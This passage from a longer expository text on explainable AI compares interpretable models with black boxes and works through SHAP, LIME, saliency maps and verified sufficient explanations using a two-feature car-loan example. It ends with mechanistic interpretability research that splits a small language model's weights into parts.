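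The graphs also exposed a fault in the records. The heart rate graph had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered zero for every normal rate.

None of these graphs showed why the pattern existed. The model contained nothing about asthma except that it lowered the risk score, and people had to supply the explanation, intensive care, from their knowledge of hospitals. A reader without that knowledge might have accepted the graph as a medical discovery. This is a good reason to show a readable model to experts in the field before using it, but weaker evidence that patients or their families would benefit from seeing the same graphs.

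### The claimed trade-off with accuracy

The 1990s researchers gave up some accuracy for a model they could read. Gunning and colleagues suggest that this choice may be common. They write that performance and explainability may inherently conflict, and that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. Their graph places neural networks high on performance and low on explainability, with decision trees at the opposite end. They call the graph "notional", and it is not based on measurements.

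Rudin strongly objects to an earlier version of this graph, which DARPA printed in its call for proposals. Neither axis has units, and it isn't clear which algorithms or data could have produced the curve. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a tree-building algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

Rudin's main claim is about *tabular data*, which comes in rows and columns with meaningful features such as income or age. She argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data once someone has prepared the features properly. Readability can also improve accuracy, because analysts who understand a model's results notice mistakes in the data, correct them and train the model again. Rudin saw this in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. When the data stayed fixed, the algorithms' performance differed by at most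 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable model can at most match the best model of any kind on the training data, and it may fit worse. But requiring readability can also improve predictions for new people by preventing the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Whether readability reduces accuracy, and by how much, has to be measured.

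Some of the measurements support Rudin. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with paired terms had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above boosted trees (0.849) and a random forest (0.846), two black boxes that each combine many decision trees. On the readmission data, it practically tied with boosted trees. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a newer generation of additive models, and Billa and colleagues consider its results strong evidence against the trade-off. Billa and colleagues did not include black boxes in their own comparison, so it can't settle whether the trade-off exists.

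In Rudin's best-known example, a list of three rules from CORELS, which uses only age, sex and earlier offences, predicted new arrests in Broward County about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. However, Rudin notes that COMPAS is not a machine-learning model and would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore a good argument against paying for a secret score, but weak evidence about what a complicated model could achieve.

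Other results show that models that can be explained in full can be less accurate. In the 2026 paper *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the most accurate black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model. This means the black box would rank the positive case higher in about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. The paper favours keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards, since this lost little of what the additive model would have shown.

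The gap has probably widened as black boxes have improved. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on tabular datasets using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In its 2025 results, the best version of the explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model, was rated 1,292 and the leading neural network 1,569. On the usual Elo scale, the network would be expected to win about 83% of direct comparisons with the additive model. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer leaderboard with 99 entries and 51 datasets, where the additive model is rated 1,254 and the leader 1,957. The leader would be expected to win about 98% of comparisons between those two.

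The new leaders are mostly *tabular foundation models*, neural networks that train on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. They did not exist when Rudin made her argument, which holds up better against the black boxes she had in mind. On the 2026 leaderboard, the additive model is still ahead of the best random forest (1,173), though behind LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees (about 1,410). The choice of interpretable model also matters, since the best linear model has only 988. But Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much, so a bank can't use them to tell how many bad loans the top model would prevent.

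Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argue that the trade-off is an artefact of how people design models. They accept that a model restricted to human concepts loses accuracy when the input contains useful information that those concepts miss. They therefore add a second component, a *residual*, which learns whatever the readable part could not. In one example, a model identifies apples from roundness and size, and its residual can also use texture. They report that language models built on this principle performed as well as equivalent opaque ones.

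This recovers the accuracy and may be a sensible compromise, but the decision can then be explained only in part. Suppose the bank kept its points table and let a neural network add or subtract up to two points. The applicant could still check her 4 points exactly and see how large the network's correction was, but she couldn't trace how the network arrived at it.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the existence of the trade-off contentious and notes that there is no objective measure of interpretability. Without one, nobody can draw a real version of the 2019 graph. But a bank can do without the graph, because it can train a good additive model and a good black box on its own loans and compare their errors. Rudin proposes making a similar comparison compulsory, so that any organisation introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

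### What 36 jurors chose

Such a comparison would show how much less accurate an explainable model is, but not whether the people affected think the explanation is worth the lost accuracy. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied this question with two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear from experts and discuss a policy problem before voting. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, for five days each. Each had 18 members, selected to resemble the population of England.

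The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice case involving the risk of reoffending. For each, they chose between three systems. An expert system gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. A random forest was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. A deep learning system was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

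"Full" meant that people could always trace the system's reasoning from start to end, which is close to the tracing test for a full explanation. "Partial" meant that people knew which variables mattered but not how.

| Scenario | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, middle accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
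| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors mostly cared about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. They noted that doctors don't normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Some jurors wanted an explanation, but not at the expense of accuracy. For the kidney decision, 13 of the 36 said it was at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would provide one.

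Jurors gave less weight to accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. They thought feedback would help rejected applicants do better next time, which is also what the refused borrower needs. Manchester's votes on recruitment split evenly between the three systems, whereas 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the partial explanation. In criminal justice, jurors worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision. Some also hoped that an explanation would help offenders change.

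These votes are useful evidence that people want different things from explanations in different settings, but the study's design limits what else we can conclude. The organisers chose accuracy levels to give jurors clear choices, not to match real systems. More explanation always came with less accuracy, so no juror could vote for an accurate system with a full explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues say explainable systems may be less accurate, citing the 2019 article by Gunning and colleagues, whose graph was not based on data. But they also acknowledge that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, in which case there is no trade-off.

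The choice of witnesses may also have contributed to the difference between medicine and the other fields. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other scenarios, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff. An unsuccessful job applicant might have made a stronger case for explanations.

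The jurors also had to trust the accuracy figures. In the pneumonia project, a model that linked asthma to lower risk would have scored better on past records, because that pattern held in those records. A jury comparing the project's network with a readable model would have heard only that the network was more accurate, and the votes on strokes and kidneys suggest that the jury would have chosen the network.

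## Partial explanations of a model's decisions

A bank that uses a black-box model for its accuracy can still partly explain what the model does. Gunning and colleagues list variable importance measures, local models and saliency maps as three kinds of partial explanation. Each comes from a calculation that keeps only some facts about the model. The omissions are easiest to see in models small enough to write out in full.

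Suppose the bank lends money for cars and uses two features. *I* is 1 if the applicant earns at least 30,000 a year, and *D* is 1 if she pays a deposit. Otherwise they are 0. The bank approves any score of 3 or more, and two suppliers offer it different formulas:

- Model A scores 2*I* + 3*ID*.
- Model B scores 3.5*I* + 1.5*D*.

In model A, a deposit earns 3 points for someone with a high income and nothing for anyone else. In model B, it earns 1.5 points for everyone.

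| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| High income, deposit | 5, approved | 5, approved |
| High income, no deposit | 2, refused | 3.5, approved |
| Low income, deposit | 0, refused | 1.5, refused |
| Low income, no deposit | 0, refused | 0, refused |

This table is a full explanation of both models. A real black box has too many possible inputs for such a table, so suppose the applicant in the top row can't see this one. Both models approve her with 5 points, and she asks why.

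### Variable importance and the Shapley value

A variable importance measure for one decision divides the score among the features. This is awkward for Model A, because a deposit adds 3 points if income is high and nothing otherwise. Game theory's standard answer comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how cooperating players could share their winnings. He imagined the players joining one at a time, credited each with the amount the total rose when they joined, and averaged each player's credit over every possible order.

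Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of this idea in machine learning and called their version SHAP. The calculation needs the applicant's features, a model that the analyst can run many times, and a *baseline*, which supplies values for the features that haven't joined yet. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

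where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, including the empty set. *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have their baseline values. The right-hand bracket is what feature *i* adds to the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Two features can join in only two orders, so each fraction is one half. The baseline is 0 for both features. In model A, income adds 2 points if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, which averages 3.5. The deposit adds nothing if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, which averages 1.5. In model B, income adds 3.5 and the deposit 1.5 in either order.

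The applicant therefore gets the same explanation from both models: 3.5 points for her income and 1.5 for her deposit. If she then doesn't pay the deposit, model A gives her 2 points and refuses her, while model B gives her 3.5 and approves her. The Shapley values are correct in both cases, but they don't show that the two features interact in model A, and this interaction decides her loan.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to split a model's score into a base score plus a value for each feature while meeting three conditions. The base score and the feature values must add up to the model's output. A feature missing from the input must be assigned zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the value assigned to that feature must not fall.

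This theorem determines the formula but not the baseline. Suppose the bank uses a typical customer with a high income and no deposit as its new baseline. Income now gets 0 in both models because the applicant has the same income as the baseline customer. The deposit gets 3 in model A and 1.5 in model B, so the new explanations do distinguish the models. The values from the old baseline and the new one both satisfy the theorem.

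In practice, software usually replaces the missing features with values from many past records and averages the results, but the explanation can depend on which records it uses. Suppose a model uses total debt and ignores monthly repayments. If the software draws the missing debt figure from all past customers, repayments get a value of zero. If it draws only from customers with similar repayments, repayments can get a nonzero value because they carry information about the debt. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. They conclude that every method of this type depends on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a ranking of features should publish the assumptions with it.

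The amount of computation required adds another approximation, because the formula needs a score for every subset of features. Three features have eight subsets, and 46 have about 70 trillion. Most programs therefore use a shortcut that works for one type of model, such as decision trees, or estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, so the figures that a bank gives its customers are often estimates of an average.

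### Local models and LIME

The best-known method for imitating a black box near one case is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of the case. For a text it removes words at random, and for a photograph it greys out patches of similar pixels. It runs the black box *f* on each copy and gives the copy a weight *π* that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it looks for the simple formula *g* with the lowest value of

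Σ *π*(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + *Ω*(*g*),

where the sum runs over the copies *z*. The first part measures how badly *g* imitates the black box, and errors on close copies count for most. *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of words or patches in the formula. The recipient sees a short list of words or patches, each with a positive or negative weight.

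For the car loan, the altered copies are the other three rows of the table. In this example, the applicant's own row has a weight of 1, rows with one change have a half, and the row with two changes has a quarter. For model B, LIME reproduces the model exactly. For model A, the best formula is −1.33 + 4*I* + 2*D*. It gives the applicant 4.67 points, close to her real score of 5. Without a deposit it gives 2.67, which correctly implies a refusal. However, she would need the whole formula to work this out, and a list of the weights 4 and 2 omits the −1.33.

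The answer depends on how quickly the row weights shrink with distance. If all four rows count equally, LIME's coefficients for model A are 3.5 and 1.5, the same as the Shapley values. As the distant rows count for less, the coefficients approach 5 and 3, the points she would lose by changing only her income or only her deposit. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its row weights by rule of thumb, and derive weights that make the same procedure return Shapley values in general. Their complaint about consistency is reasonable, but an applicant who wants to know about one small change may be better served by a narrow neighbourhood than by an average that includes people unlike her.

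LIME can expose bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of messages outside its training set correctly. LIME showed that one of the classifier's predictions relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy score did not reveal that the classifier would probably fail on messages from other sources.

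LIME also can't express some patterns. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of patches will reveal this, because the colour covers the whole picture. And if the black box is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, no linear formula will fit it well. LIME can measure how well its formula matches the black box on the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this score to the user.

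### Saliency maps

LIME was slow on photographs in 2016, taking around ten minutes for each prediction of a large image network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had already described a much faster method. It starts with a picture *P*₀, a trained network and a class such as "dog", for which the network computes a score *S*. Near *P*₀, a straight-line formula approximates the score:

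*S*(*P*) ≈ *w* · *P* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*P* at *P*₀.

Here *w* is the *gradient*, a list of how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and *b* is a constant. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list, using the same procedure that adjusts the weights in training. For a colour picture, the gradient has three numbers per pixel. The method ignores their signs and uses the largest as the brightness of that pixel in the map.

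Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects. Their entry in a 2013 competition had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although their network was trained without being given the location of any object. The maps clearly contain information about where objects are. The result is weaker evidence about the network's reasoning, because a map could outline a dog that had little effect on the score.

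Because the map omits the gradient's signs, a viewer can't tell whether a bright pixel counted for or against "dog". The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it may not predict what would happen if someone covered the dog's head. The map also doesn't show how the network combines the pixels.

The same calculation works for the car loan if *I* and *D* can take values between 0 and 1. In model A, the applicant's gradient is 5 for income and 3 for the deposit. These add up to 8, which is more than her whole score.

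| Method | Model A: income, deposit | Model B: income, deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 3.5, 1.5 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 4, 2 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| Gradient | 5, 3 | 3.5, 1.5 |

All of these figures are correct. The methods agree on model B because each feature has the same effect regardless of the other's value. They disagree on model A because they measure different things: an average over orders, the best fit to a set of neighbours, and the effect of a tiny change.

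### Testing saliency maps on random networks

Two models with such different formulas can share an explanation, so how far can a model change before its explanation does? In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested an extreme case. They made a saliency map from a trained image network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and remade the map after each layer. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the original learned should change.

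In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures, so that a photograph of a shirt might be labelled "shoe". They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which computes a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Some other methods gave mixed results. For example, integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one. Its map of a bird still looked like the bird after several layers were randomized, although the signs of its values no longer matched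 those in the original map.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People expect the outline of a bird to matter when a network recognises a bird, so they can mistake a map that only traces outlines for an explanation.

Later work makes these failures look less serious. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures. It used pictures containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name. The earlier failures probably arose because a trained network and a random one both respond to an object's outline when it is the only object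 in a photograph.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image network and found that randomising the weights changed the maps considerably. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. Shapley values would pass a similar test on most models, yet they can't distinguish model A from model B.

### When methods disagree

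Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

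The interviewees did not mind if the numbers differed. All but one thought that values from different methods were not comparable, and they cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement, compared six methods on four datasets, and found frequent disagreement. The simplest measure is the share of the top *k* features, such as the top five, that two methods have in common. Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

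In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

A better measuring tool will not remove all of this disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method of this kind can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable requirements. They argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense, because each follows from its own assumptions. This seems right for model A, where Shapley values and gradients measure different things. But if two programs are both meant to compute Shapley values with the same baseline, a conflict between their results suggests an error.

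*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement between SHAP and LIME as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason for an analyst to examine the case before acting. This is a sensible way to find problems, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In model A, all three methods rank income above the deposit and give both a positive sign, so all six of Krishna's measures would show perfect agreement, but the applicant would still not know that she needs the deposit.

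Explanations can differ even when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and got different explanations. This is the reverse of the car loan example, where different models share an explanation. If a bank replaced one model with another, the reasons it gives customers could change even if no decision did.

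Explanations can also depend on how the data is represented. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the model fixed and compared explanations that used a feature's exact value with explanations that used broad bands, such as an income of 20,000 to 40,000. The banding changed the predicted class in at most 5.8% of cases, but up to 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP values with no change of class. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs of LIME, a result that reflects LIME's randomness as much as its stability. The changes were mostly in the size of the values, and the most important feature usually stayed the same. Banding would therefore cause fewer problems for a bank that reports only the top reason for a refusal than for one that reports points for each feature.

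### Whether explanations must be wrong

Rudin thinks no improvement in these methods can fix the underlying problem. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. An explanation completely faithful to what the black box computes would be equivalent to it, so the bank could use the explanation to make its decisions and throw the black box away. Since people can read the explanation, the original model would have been interpretable. An explanation of a real black box must therefore be inaccurate for some inputs.

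She adds that a small error rate is enough to destroy trust. If a readable tree agrees with the bank's network on 90% of applicants, one applicant in ten gets a false explanation. If nobody can tell which explanations are false, no applicant can rely on the one she gets.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept something close to Rudin's premise. They say an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model. They conclude that an explanation should at least be faithful near the case it explains, whereas Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

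Her argument works for the kind of explanation she describes, a second model that copies most of the first one's behaviour. A small tree that matched the network on every possible applicant would make the network redundant. Lundberg and Lee would agree about simple models. They write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

An explanation can be true without covering everything, so not every explanation is wrong. "Without a deposit, you would have scored 2 and we would have refused you" is completely true of model A. Model A is still needed, because that sentence doesn't cover people with low incomes. Exact Shapley values are also true if the bank describes them as averages from a baseline of zero, and become false only if someone presents them as the points that each feature would always add. Rudin's conclusion applies to explanations that are readable, true and complete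 all at once. A printout of every weight isn't readable, a 90% accurate tree isn't entirely true, and the sentence about the deposit isn't complete.

This reply depends on knowing that the partial statement is true, and matching the model's outputs doesn't establish that. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that imitated the score and included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula can use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond these correlations. ProPublica's formula summarised how the scores varied between groups, which may matter for fairness, but it was not evidence of how COMPAS computed them.

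A partial explanation can be true but useless. Rudin shows maps of the parts of a dog picture that an image network relies on. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" is almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so even if both are accurate, neither explains why the network chose the first label. The Shapley values for the car loan have the same weakness. The risk of uselessness is a better objection to partial explanations than the claim that they must be false. Explainers can meet it by choosing a partial explanation that fits what the recipient needs to decide.

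### Explanations that come with a proof

Some partial explanations carry a mathematical guarantee. Under the bank's earlier points table, for instance, "You missed two payments" settles the refusal by itself. A *sufficient explanation* is a set of features like this. As Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, define it, a set *S* is sufficient for a model *f* and an applicant *x* if

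*f*(*x̃*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x̃* that matches *x* on *S* and lies within a distance *ε* of *x*.

If the features in *S* keep their values, the decision stays the same, even when all the other features vary within the stated range. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small sufficient set.

Sufficient explanations distinguish the two car loan models. Suppose each feature can be 0 or 1, in any combination. In model B, a high income is sufficient, because the applicant keeps her loan with or without a deposit. In model A, neither feature is sufficient alone, so the smallest sufficient explanation contains both. She learns from this explanation that the deposit might matter, which she didn't learn from the Shapley values.

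The range over which the features can vary is part of the explanation. Suppose *I* and *D* could take any value from 0.9 to 1.1. Model A's lowest score would then be 4.23 and model B's 4.5, so neither could produce a refusal. No feature would need to stay fixed, so the smallest sufficient explanation for both models would be empty. The guarantee would be true, but it would not cover an application without a deposit.

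To find a sufficient explanation of a neural network's decision, researchers use a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that no input in the range changes the decision. The standard procedure starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if the decision is no longer certain without it. After one pass, none of the features still fixed can be dropped on its own, but a different order might have produced a much smaller set. Finding the smallest set can require checking every subset, and each check may be very slow.

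Bassan and colleagues found a faster method for neural additive models, additive models whose curves are small neural networks. Because the features don't interact, their program can work out separately how far each one could push the score towards the opposite decision. It sorts the features by this amount, then repeatedly halves the list to find how many it has to fix. On a credit dataset, the smallest explanations contained 3.8 features on average and took 133 seconds each. The standard procedure took 474 seconds and returned 12.4 features when it went through them in an arbitrary order. On a home-equity loan dataset, the new method still found smaller sets but took 318 seconds, compared with 146 for the standard procedure.

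Using 1,000 evenly spaced test values instead of the verifier took about five seconds and gave shorter explanations, but only 31% of them were actually sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. Most explanations that pass many tests can therefore still be insufficient, even when the model is simple enough to plot.

Interactions such as the 3*ID* in model A make the smallest sufficient explanation much harder to find. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that once a model includes interactions among even a small, fixed number of features, this task is as hard in the worst case as it is for neural networks in general. They found two ways to avoid this difficulty. One is to require a stricter guarantee, in which the program uses the worst value of a shared feature for each term of the formula separately, even if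 those values differ. This guarantee is easier to check, but the explanation may fix more features than necessary. The other is to limit the model so that features interact only within small separate groups.

Small groups produced shorter explanations than the standard procedure on all nine datasets tested. On German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, the average explanation used 31% of the features and took 3.6 minutes, compared with 66% and about 51 minutes for the standard procedure. Explanations with the stricter guarantee used 65% of the features on this dataset. All of these results allow the other features to move by a distance of at most 0.1, so a large change in circumstances could still lead to a different decision.

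For pictures, checking one pixel at a time takes too long. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaced the exact verifier with fast, cautious estimates of how much a whole batch of pixels could affect the result. If the estimate shows that a batch is harmless, the batch can safely be left out of the explanation. Otherwise its pixels stay in, whether or not they are needed. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the average explanation had 122 of the 784 pixels and took 5.6 seconds, against 160 pixels and 57 seconds for the best earlier method. On one of two networks for road signs, FAME was ten times faster but its explanations were slightly larger.

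These networks are tiny compared with widely used image networks, which have tens of millions of weights. The digit network has fewer than 4,000, and the largest network that Boumazouza and colleagues tried has somewhat more than 100,000. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on that largest network. FAME took about 32 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics processor and freed 241 of the 1,024 pixels on average. The explanation therefore consisted of the other 783, about three quarters of the picture, and guaranteed the result only against colour changes too small for most people to notice.

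Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. A bank could use these methods today on a small network with a few dozen features, if it can wait several minutes for each explanation. Many such networks are additive, so for those the bank could also give its analysts the curves that show each feature's contribution.

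## How much of a language model can be explained

The largest network in those tests of guaranteed explanations had somewhat more than 100,000 weights. A *language model*, a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, usually has at least tens of millions, and the largest have trillions. Many developers publish all their models' weights, or *parameters*, but as with the bank's neural network, nobody can find the reason for an answer just by reading them.

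A language model is hard to explain partly because its weights have no labels. In the bank's points rule, each weight belongs to a named feature such as income. In a language model, most weights connect *neurons*, units that each calculate one number from the numbers before them. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to the model having more concepts to represent than neurons, and therefore spreading each concept over many neurons.

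Neurons also work in combination. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons, which is tiny by current standards but has about 10²⁸ routes from its inputs to its output. The paper's program finds the strongest routes without listing the rest. Strong routes can cancel each other out. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one neuron was very active on pictures of a 3 but barely changed the score for "3", because it raised the score through some routes and lowered it by almost as much through others. Anyone measuring only its net effect would have concluded that it hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues applied the method to image networks and a model of the mouse retina, not to language models.

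### What would count as a full explanation

A printout of the weights passes the tracing test, so a team led from the AI company Goodfire set a more demanding standard. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write that a full explanation should amount to "an end-to-end algorithm that is essentially equivalent" to the one the network implements. A reader could run such an explanation without the network and get the same outputs by the same steps. A decision tree that imitates a network would fail this test even if its outputs always matched the network's, because it computes them differently.

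Rudin used a similar equivalence to argue that a perfect explanation would make the black box redundant. Bushnaq and colleagues treat it as the goal of *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. ("Interpretability" here concerns the model's mechanism, not whether a particular recipient understands the account.)

The criterion alone is too easy to meet, since the network is equivalent to itself. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add the more difficult demands that people be able to understand small parts of the network separately, from short descriptions, and combine those explanations into an explanation of the whole.

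### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. More than half of these belong to a table that translates between words and lists of numbers, which they left alone. The rest are mostly in 24 *matrices*, grids of weights that each turn one list of numbers into another. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each matrix *W* into a sum of simple parts:

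*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part has two patterns, *v* and *u*. It multiplies *u* by the dot product of *v* and the incoming list *x*, which measures how well they match, and writes the result to the outgoing list. Suppose *v* is (1, −1) and *u* is (0, 2). If *x* is (5, 3), the dot product is 5 − 3 = 2, so the part writes (0, 4). If *x* is (4, 4), the dot product is zero and the part writes nothing. A part that is essential for one text can therefore be irrelevant to another.

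A matrix can be split in endless ways, and most would be meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts with four properties:

- *Parameter-faithful*: the parts add up to the original weights. A leftover part makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
- *Minimal*: as few parts as possible matter for any one input.
- *Mechanistically faithful*: any set of parts that includes the important ones is enough to produce the network's output.
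- *Simple*: each part does as little as possible. The *u* and *v* form ensures some of this, and a penalty discourages parts that matter for many inputs.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest to achieve. A second network estimates how important each part is at each word, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by a number between *g* and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. If the estimates are right, the output should hardly change, whichever numbers the method picks. Nobody could try every combination, so training uses random ones and *adversarial* ones, which a search program selects to do as much damage as possible.

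Suppose one part adds 4 points to a score and another subtracts 4. Removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test could make both look unimportant. The adversary would remove only one, changing the score by 4. The adversarial test also rules out methods that invent a separate part for every training text, each built to reproduce the right output for that text. Those parts would work perfectly one at a time and reveal nothing about the network, but they would interfere with each other when the adversary switched several on.

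The method had room for 38,912 parts and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one word. This description is much shorter than a list of millions of weights, but it loses a lot. With every part switched on and the leftover removed, the model predicted new text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the supposedly important parts switched on, it matched the original after 12% of its training. The parts withstood about 20 steps of adversarial search fairly well but failed completely at 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue against aiming for perfect resistance, because an adversary can exploit random interference between unused parts, but they do not know how much resistance is enough.

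### Why the model predicts "her"

Given the words "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues found 150 parts behind this prediction and followed the two strongest routes. One carries information about being female from "princess" to "lost" through *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between words. The other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. When they removed the last part of the "princess" route from the original model, its top prediction changed to "his".

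Repeating the search without the adversary yielded six parts that appeared to be enough. They formed almost exactly the same two routes, and with nothing else switched on, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original. Under adversarial removal, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the word, but they do not suppress other routes that lead to different words.

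Most readers would prefer the six-part explanation. It is short, plausible and made of real parts of the model, so it illustrates Gilpin's worry that people trust simple explanations too readily. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the earlier research on such circuits has the same problem, because it tested them without an adversary. Their own 150-part explanation is also incomplete, since the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443, and they did not try to understand all 150 parts.

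They also call their explanations incomplete for a more basic reason. Their diagram of the 150 parts shows how strongly each part influenced the next for this one sentence, but not the rule that connects them. Similarly, a customer who learns that her income added 3 points to her score still can't work out what a higher income would have added. Nobody could compute the model's output from the diagram alone, so it does not meet the criterion. The method for estimating influence can also be wrong, for instance when attention is so strongly fixed on one word that small changes have almost no effect.

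Such partial knowledge can still be useful. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one part of the model by hand and got it to complete emoticons with a surprised face. However, retraining the model on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers had chosen this task because it looked easy to edit.

### Attribution graphs in a commercial model

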